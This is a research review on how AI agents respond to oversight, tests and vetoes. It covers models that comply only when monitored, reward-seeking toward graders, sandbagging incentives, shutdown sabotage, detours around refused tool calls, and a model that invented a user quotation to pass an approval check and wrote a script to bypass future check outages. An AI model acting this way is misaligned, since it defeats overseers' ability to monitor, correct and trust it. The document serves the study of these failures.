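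Commitment matters more if the AI remembers its earlier tests. The developer can then keep the AI uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. This also works in the limit, but only with a binding commitment, because any such scheme must sometimes deploy an AI blindly, and a misaligned one will then certainly take the bad action. A developer who is free to back out will do so, which makes the tests useless. With hidden tests, the developer can screen out misaligned AIs even without a commitment.

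An AI may find clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer who commits in advance can still screen almost perfectly when the AI sees noisy signals. According to the abstract of a talk on the model, listed by OxTalks, this holds for signals of any precision. The 90% cue from the earlier calculation helps explain why. An AI that took the bad action whenever the cue was missing would fail a tenth of its tests. It would pass 20 tests in a row 12% of the time, and 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time. The cue is much less useful to this AI than to the agent in the small model, because a single failure can end the AI's chance of deployment, while the agent loses only 10 points when a check catches it and then carries on.

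The result assumes that the developer can build tests resembling the real task, which is hard when the task involves other people, large sums of money or months of work. It also assumes that the AI already has a goal and reasons strategically about the tests.

### Training only on monitored episodes

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning could turn a weak tendency of this kind into a firm policy. They began with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model, and gave it four traits that they thought ordinary training might produce:

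- It wants to give as much help as possible to all users over time, and values its own continued operation only as a means to that.
- It treats rules as facts that have consequences, and follows them only when the consequences justify it.
- It acts on what is likely, not on the worst case.
- It knows how to read signs of oversight.

The first three traits came mainly from 11,298 synthetic documents, none of which mentioned monitoring of the assistant. The researchers then trained the model on 718 example tasks. The 100 examples about oversight taught it what a monitoring file means but did not teach it to act differently because of one. Eighty of them formed matched pairs in which the model took the same actions whether or not the file reported a reviewer.

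The modified model then practised three tasks, each with a company policy that made it less helpful:

- In the typecheck task, it submits code for a user. The policy tells it to skip the error check for users on the free plan, although fixing the errors would serve them better.
- In the sales task, it must steer every customer to the expensive Pro plan, although the free one suits them.
- In the sandbag task, it must pass questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model.

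A file in the workspace showed whether a reviewer was watching. The policy document included a warning that the company could halt the deployment if a reviewer found a departure from the policy.

The researchers calculated rewards only on monitored episodes. In the sales task, selling the Pro plan scored 1 and everything else scored 0, so a model that always followed the policy and one that followed it only when watched both scored 1 every time. Reinforcement learning favours one behaviour over another only when their rewards differ, so training gave no advantage to always complying. Compliance in monitored sales episodes reached 100% within the first eight of 20 training steps. After that, nearly all answers to a given request earned the same reward, so further training could do little to change how the model behaved in unmonitored episodes.

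The researchers ran each task four times. They chose a stopping point for each run by a rule that looked only at monitored compliance, as a developer would, and then continued training to see what happened. The average oversight gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | At the stopping point | At step 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 95 | 96 |
| Typecheck | 1 | 61 | 66 |
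| Sandbag | 18 | 43 | 10 |

(The last column comes from smaller samples.)

Before this training, the model rarely followed the sales policy when watched and never when unwatched. Afterwards, it almost always followed the policy when watched, but still almost never when unwatched. In its written reasoning, the model weighed the harm of overcharging one customer against the harm to all future users if a reviewer took the assistant out of service. An automatic classifier attributed 92–100% of the model's compliance when watched to this kind of reasoning, up from 2–26% before training. Nobody has yet checked the classifier against human judgements.

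In all four sandbag runs and one typecheck run, the gap closed as further training spread compliance to unmonitored episodes. A developer who saw only monitored behaviour could not have told these runs from the others. The runs lasted only twenty steps, so the remaining gaps might have closed with more training.

### What the control and the replications add

The researchers also trained a control model that had been taught only how to read the monitoring file. In the sales task, the control started with a larger gap than the modified model (35 points against 10), but it mostly complied because it treated the policy as a rule. Reinforcement learning tended to spread this compliance to unmonitored episodes. Its gaps at the stopping point were 6, 12, 31 and 39 points, far below the modified model's. In the sandbag task, it followed the policy about 96% of the time from the start, whether or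 not it was being watched.

The control's lack of a gap in the typecheck task is weaker evidence, because the control rarely read the monitoring file there and almost never followed the policy, even after training. It hadn't learned either to always comply or to comply when watched. The comparison suggests that the implanted traits mattered, but the control also received much less training than the modified model, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the traits' content and how much from the extra training.

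Attempts to repeat the sales result on other models had mixed success. With Qwen3.8-27B, three of four runs reached gaps of 96 to 100 points, and the fourth ended at 87. But in one of the two runs whose reasoning the researchers classified, the model mostly complied because it accepted the policy. With the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the gap was 31 points before reinforcement learning and 25 after. The method failed on the Nemotron models. Two of them rarely opened the monitoring file, and the largest mostly followed the policy for its own sake and ended with a small gap.

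The study shows that reinforcement learning can amplify such a tendency, but not that it usually does. The researchers chose traits that would lead to conditional compliance, and worded the requests in each task to bring out the motive they wanted to study. The learned policy carried over to the other two tasks, with average gaps of 42 to 92 points, but not to an outside test about self-preservation. In that test, reinforcement learning made the model less likely to misreport a recommendation to replace it.

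One follow-up test bears directly on predictability. When the file reported that nobody was watching, the trained Kimi models followed the policy in at most 5% of episodes in the typecheck and sales tasks. When the researchers removed every sign of whether anyone was watching, the Kimi models complied in about half of episodes, and trained Qwen3.8-27B models almost always complied. The models had learned to help the user when told they were alone, but were much more careful without that assurance. The version without these signs also left out the policy document's section on reviews, so the missing cue may not explain all of the improvement.

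The experiment did not directly test vetoes, because nobody blocked the model's actions and the threat to halt its deployment was only a sentence in a document.

### Varied training and pleasing the grader

One remedy is to grade some episodes in which the file reports no reviewer. If these made up a tenth of the graded episodes in the sales task, a model that always complied would average 1 and a model that complied only when watched would average 0.9, so training would favour the first. But a model could also learn that the file is unreliable and look for better signs of what the grader rewards.

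Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this second outcome in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in everyday use. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intentions act alike.

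To separate a model's concern for its grader from its concern for the company leadership's wishes, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter how and a leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task no matter how. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A model that cared only about the leadership's wishes would keep its promise more often in the first case, and one that cared only about the grader would do so in the second.

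The researchers applied this test to two versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reinforcement learning had made the model much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more often with the grader over users or the company on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences between the other authorities changed little. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt might have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognised such statements as a test and chose the answer that would look good.

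For an overseer, this is partly good news, since the late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. But Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing keeps such a model following the developer's intentions once it thinks nobody is grading. Their main comparisons set the grader against another authority, so they are only indirect evidence about how it behaves then.

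They also doubt that more varied training would solve the problem, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well on almost every task. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes spread evenly over 100 tasks. A habit that helps in only one task has about 100 chances to earn a reward, while attention to the grader can earn one in all 10,000 episodes. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

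There is little evidence for this from real models. The o3 results show reward-seeking rising over a training run, but they compare early and late versions of the model, not narrow and varied training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. Such measurements could settle whether variety in training itself increases reward-seeking.

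Until then, an overseer has good reason to grade some episodes that look unmonitored. Otherwise, a model that complies only when it thinks it is being watched earns the same reward as one that always complies. Good results in those episodes still wouldn't show whether the model accepts the standard or has become better at guessing when it is being graded.

### How often models suspect a test

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also measured suspicion directly by asking the model five questions after each episode about whether the episode had been an evaluation. The original Kimi K2.6 answered that essentially every episode had been one, whether monitored or not. But in its reasoning during the sales task, it had raised the possibility in only 25% of monitored episodes and 10% of unmonitored ones. Unprompted remarks may therefore understate suspicion, but direct questions may also create it, since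 several of the model's explanations cited the question itself as evidence of a test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested helps it tell when the overseer is checking only if that suspicion is more common in checked cases than in unchecked ones. This was true of the modified models after reinforcement learning, which called 63–70% of monitored episodes evaluations, depending on the task, compared with 31–54% of unmonitored ones. They often named the monitoring file as their reason, yet they mentioned a possible test in their reasoning in fewer than 1% of episodes.

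The agents' suspicion that the situation wasn't real can't explain why they broke the policy when unmonitored, because that was when they were most confident that it was real. The suspicion might explain some of their compliance when monitored, although their written reasoning almost always gave the reviewer and the threat to the deployment as the reason.

A model's written reasoning may also omit its suspicion entirely. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than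 a remark in the model's reasoning because it shows that the model was using the information.

### Predictable standards and predictable timing

The argument for hiding when checks happen doesn't extend to hiding what they look for. In the tasks that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues built, the model could predict both, because the policy document set out the standard and the file revealed the timing. In the game that Chen and colleagues analyse, the AI knows the rule for deployment in advance and is unsure only whether the current task is a test.

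An agent can learn a rule from refusals only if the refusals follow one. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a mathematical model of an agent that learns from what humans reward in each situation. The agent comes to do a task every time where people always reward it, and stops where they never do. Where people are divided, it ends up doing the task about as often as they reward it. If one in three reviewers allowed it to delete old backups, it would end up trying about a third of the time. More feedback of the same kind would only make it reproduce the disagreement more exactly.

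Inconsistency also makes a rule slower to learn. Suppose an overseer might be applying any of 64 equally plausible rules. If every verdict follows the true rule, six well-chosen examples can identify it, because each can eliminate half of the remaining candidates. If a fifth of the verdicts are wrong at random, the agent needs about 22 examples on average, by an information-theoretic calculation, and if two fifths are wrong, it needs about 207. An overseer who states the rule may not need any refusals to convey it, though the agent may still need a reason to obey.

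Unpredictable timing causes a milder form of the same problem, because when an action goes through, the agent can't tell whether the overseer approved it or didn't check it. Suppose an agent thinks an action is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the overseer checks 30% of actions and refuses every forbidden one it checks. If the action goes through, the chance that it is forbidden falls only from 50% to 41%. If the overseer then reveals that the action was checked and approved, the chance falls to zero. Overseers can therefore keep checks secret beforehand and disclose them afterwards. If the checks are truly random, the agent can't use past ones to predict future ones.

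Announced standards also have drawbacks. An agent that knows exactly where the line is can stay just on the permitted side of it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) describes another problem. Leading AI developers commonly base deployment decisions on how capable a model appears in evaluations. If greater capability brings tighter restrictions, a model that wants to operate freely has a reason to underperform, which is known as sandbagging. This incentive arises because the rule measures capability. A rule about conduct, such as a ban on deleting backups, instead gives an agent that wants approval a reason to leave the backups alone.

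Some vetoes can safely be predictable in timing as well. A nightly shutdown, for example, doesn't depend on the agent's conduct, so knowing when it will happen doesn't weaken any deterrent. Secrecy is useful for checks meant to detect or deter misconduct that the agent could postpone until nobody was watching. Even then, the agent can safely know about the checks if they cover every action of a dangerous kind.

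No experiment seems to have varied the predictability of standards separately from the predictability of timing. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a design that would suit varying the predictability of standards. One copy of a language model receives a reward with probability 0.9 after one answer and 0.1 after any other. A second copy receives the same rewards in the same episodes, whatever it answers. The researchers then compare how quickly the two copies learn something new.

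If vetoes replaced rewards, both copies would receive the same number at the same moments, but only one could learn a rule from them. Researchers could then give each copy a way to disable oversight and see which used it more. They would need to control for what each copy had practised, since the copies in the original experiment came to answer differently during training. To study timing, they could keep the standard for vetoes fixed and let only one copy see when the overseer was checking.

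## What schedules people can keep and how deployed agents respond

An overseer's check rate and error rate depend on how much the overseer has to read, though the calculations so far have mostly treated them as numbers that someone can set. A person who must approve every command soon stops reading closely, so asking for approval more often can lead to fewer and worse refusals. The effect on the agent depends on whether refusals affect only its current session or also change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

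### How many dangerous commands people catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

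Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. The company tested for carelessness with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

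Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. The trial did not test prompts that appear once a day or once a week, which people might read more carefully. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do use their judgement on some requests, though they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

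The testers risked little because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the check would have stopped safe ones. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

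### What such vetoes can teach

In the small model, these refusals would give an agent that learned from them only a weak signal. Suppose people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of acceptable ones, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. (The two figures come from different groups of people, so the result is only a rough guide.) With a temptation of 2, a veto must then take away at least 19 points to make good behaviour worthwhile. The minimum was 4.4 points for the overseer in the original example, who stopped half of all bad actions and 5% of good ones. After 50 prompts, when people catch only 5% of dangerous commands, a veto must take away at least 100 points.

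Most refusals would also have nothing to do with danger. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, only about one refusal in 220 would stop a dangerous one. The rest might still be sensible, for instance if the agent was editing the wrong file, but an agent trained on them would learn much more about its user's preferences than about safety. Even an agent whose only goal was to help might stop asking, because in the off-switch game, a robot that is 95% sure of its proposal would do better by bypassing an overseer with these error rates.

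Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow any command, either explicitly or in effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. When a rule allows a command, the probability of a human veto is zero, and an agent that could read the rule would know this in advance. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules for this reason.

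Auto mode also hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If users are as inattentive as the testers were, an agent that keeps trying will eventually face a weaker reviewer. Users may be more alert after a series of blocked actions, but Anthropic gives no figures on this.

### How overseers lose their skills

Resting lets an overseer recover from a tiring session, but not from losing the expertise needed to judge the agent's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents causes this loss. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are to step in.

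Their paper reviews existing research and contains no new experiment. In one study they cite, experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies link long use of AI systems to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Much of this evidence comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays, so it supports the general worry better than it supports any estimate of how quickly an overseer's vetoes get worse.

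In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied supervision directly, but only over short tasks. Their agents used websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. People who watched an agent and could override it helped it avoid more of these designs, but some still worked. Supervising also took mental effort and narrowed people's attention.

Reducing the number of requests saves an overseer's attention but also gives them less practice. The fading interventions used to train robot arms, for example, leave the operator with less and less to do. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate pauses to the agent's work, rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. They also warn that training could reinforce poor oversight, since developers commonly train models on human feedback. If a developer counts every click on "approve"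 as a judgement that the action was good, later models will learn from the dangerous commands that people approved without proper review.

### More interventions or better ones

Approvals and refusals change an agent permanently only if a developer trains on them. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and a refusal is just text in the session. The agent can take it into account until the session ends, but usually starts the next one without it. Experiments on such agents measure how they react to being stopped, and any lasting disposition they have comes from earlier training.

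In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied a program that could override a language model whose weights were fixed. At each step, the program could choose the kind of move the model made next: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. Across nine rules for when to override, those that intervened more often tended to have lower task scores (correlation −0.77). Two rules that overrode every decision scored about 0.30, while the researchers' own rule scored 0.45.

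The nine rules differed in more than frequency. Another comparison kept the same controller and varied only the timing of its handovers. The controller handed control back after proposing the same kind of move a set number of times in a row.

| Repeats before handing back | Decisions overridden | Change in score, familiar types of task | Change in score, new types of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9–10% | +0.038 | +0.036 |
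| 3 | 19–20% | +0.036 | +0.023 |
| 4 | 31–32% | +0.035 | +0.004 |
| 5 | 42–44% | +0.012 | −0.007 |

A controller that never handed back control overrode 93% of decisions and lowered the score by 0.071. One likely reason is that it had learned from examples in which it stepped in once and then left the model alone, so its predictions didn't account for repeated overrides. A higher limit also makes overrides continue later into a task, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of frequency. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that frequency may not be the only explanation. They also found that irreversible actions without proper authorisation became more common under their controller, even where the score improved, so the study is about competence rather than safety.

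On coding tasks, the quality of interventions mattered more than their number. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained a small model to review a coding agent's actions before they ran. The reviewer could let an action through, hold it back with a suggestion, or pause the agent to ask a person. The researchers judged each intervention using only what was known when it happened, and compared the results with two other methods on 50 tasks:

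| Reviewer | Interventions | Judged beneficial | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 15 |
| A similar model with instructions but no special training | 24 | 1 | 16 |
| A model that commented after every five steps | 284 | 3 | 10 |
| The trained reviewer | 242 | 109 | 22 |

The agent did worse with the reviewer that intervened most often than with no reviewer, but the trained reviewer helped even though it intervened almost as often.

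Two other versions of the trained reviewer raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the errors that mattered, and the agent solved only 17 and 18 tasks with them. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent can sometimes recognise a harmless false alarm and carry on, whereas a missed error takes effect. Mistaken stops did more harm to Pronovost and colleagues' lander, probably because each one ended the episode. The coding agent lost only a step and could read the reason. These differences between versions are small, though, and a change intended only to save computation also reduced the number of solved tasks from 22 to 18.

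Neither study shows that the agents learned an attitude to oversight. Their weights never changed, so nothing carried over from one task to the next, and the agents had no way to escape their overseers. A lower score after many interventions may only mean that the interruptions disrupted the work.

### What models do after a refusal

How often models comply with a refusal depends partly on what counts as complying. In 268 valid episodes of *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, no model took an action that had been denied, though the true rate of such violations could still be as high as 1.4%. Some models made the opposite mistake and asked again after receiving approval.

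*From Denial to Detour* (2026) measured whether the agent reached the same result with another tool. All nine models did this less often after a refusal than after a technical fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points, but some still did it in up to 30% of runs. When the message gave no reason for the failure, they switched tools about as often as after a fault. A bare error message gives the agent no sign that anyone objected, and the agent apparently treats it as an obstacle to solve.

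Giving a reason also helps an agent find an acceptable alternative. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. A program checked each action against a formal version of the company's policy. In some runs it simply refused the action, while in others it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Explanations reduced repeated attempts at blocked actions, from about 1.9 to 1.4 per refused action in one small model. The share of refused actions that the agents later corrected rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Four of the five models completed more tasks with explanations than with bare refusals, but the largest model completed fewer.

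The exact wording can matter even more, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found with a search tool that refused to return results. Two models, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B, correctly declined to answer the question 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, no more often than after an empty list of results. An explanation raised this to 83.7% and a direct instruction to 92.5%. When the tool returned passages with only a mild warning, the models declined 29.2% of the time.

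By contrast, Search-R1 declined less than 1% of the time. After refusals it searched more, going from about three calls per question to nearly five on one set of questions. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning reported a finding it had never seen. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, was no more compliant than Sonnet 5.5, so an overseer can't assume that better models will treat a refusal as final.

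### What models do when told to stop

A notice that asks an agent to stop is weaker than a veto, because the agent can ignore it. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested such notices on servers, mostly with models that are now old. When a notice shown at connection stated that automated access was forbidden, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o withdrew 55–75% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs when its instructions stated that the owner had authorised the work, which may well have been the right decision.

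A notice halfway through a task worked less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were checking a server's health when they received a message to halt, and they carried on in all 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the message when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs under the same conditions. When the surrounding software ended the session instead, the agent stopped in all 120 runs across six models.

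Some models go further and interfere with the shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time in some cases. This happened even when they were explicitly instructed to leave it alone. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly that instruction was worded and on where it appeared. A later version of the study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message, a result that surprised the researchers.

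Thorstad argues that these results are weaker than they look, because clarifying the instructions further can reduce the resistance, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and because the results for most of the thirteen models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes supporting research by Google DeepMind, which traced earlier findings of blackmail and other shutdown avoidance largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's original goal.

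Ambiguous instructions may not explain all of this behavior. Fortune also reports on experiments led by Dawn Song at Berkeley, in which models acted to keep another model from being shut down. According to Song, the prompt didn't mention protecting the other model. The models had only a task and documents describing their relationship with it. The scenarios were artificial, though, and an unprompted action in one doesn't show how often a model would resist a clear order from its user.

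### Workarounds in everyday use

Records of real work avoid some of these problems, although the rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that in the company's internal use, the model got around a restriction to finish a user's task in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. In one case, it passed a check that required the user's approval by inventing a quotation from the user. The company's monitors found no long-term strategy to evade oversight.

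That rate is a share of all responses, and most responses probably never run into a restriction. If one response in a hundred followed a refusal, up to 1% of refusals could have led to a workaround, and if only one in a thousand did, up to 10% could have. The monitors may also have missed some cases, because the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

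In Anthropic's tests before release, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to bypass required human approval, but less likely than Mythos 5. It also ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models. Two months later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that its successor was less likely to leave its test environment in controlled tests. Newer models are therefore not steadily becoming more evasive, at least on these measures.

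Some of the workarounds followed a malfunction rather than a refusal. During an outage of the automated check, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around future outages and saved it as a reusable skill, a file of instructions that later sessions can load. Its reaction to one outage could affect later sessions without any change to the model's weights. An overseer who wants to know what an agent has learned from being blocked should also look at its saved files.

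The system card also describes training that rewarded getting past a barrier. Some computer tasks used in reinforcement learning began at a login screen without supplying a password, and the model earned reward by guessing one. Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks that required a login. All of its production models tried to guess or find credentials in every task, and Mythos 5.1 took more extreme steps in about 20% of runs. Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it, and removed those tasks from future training.

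This is the closest evidence from a deployed model that reward for getting past a block can produce a lasting habit. However, the block was a login screen rather than a human veto, and it is hard to tell how much the faulty tasks contributed because there is no comparison model trained without them.
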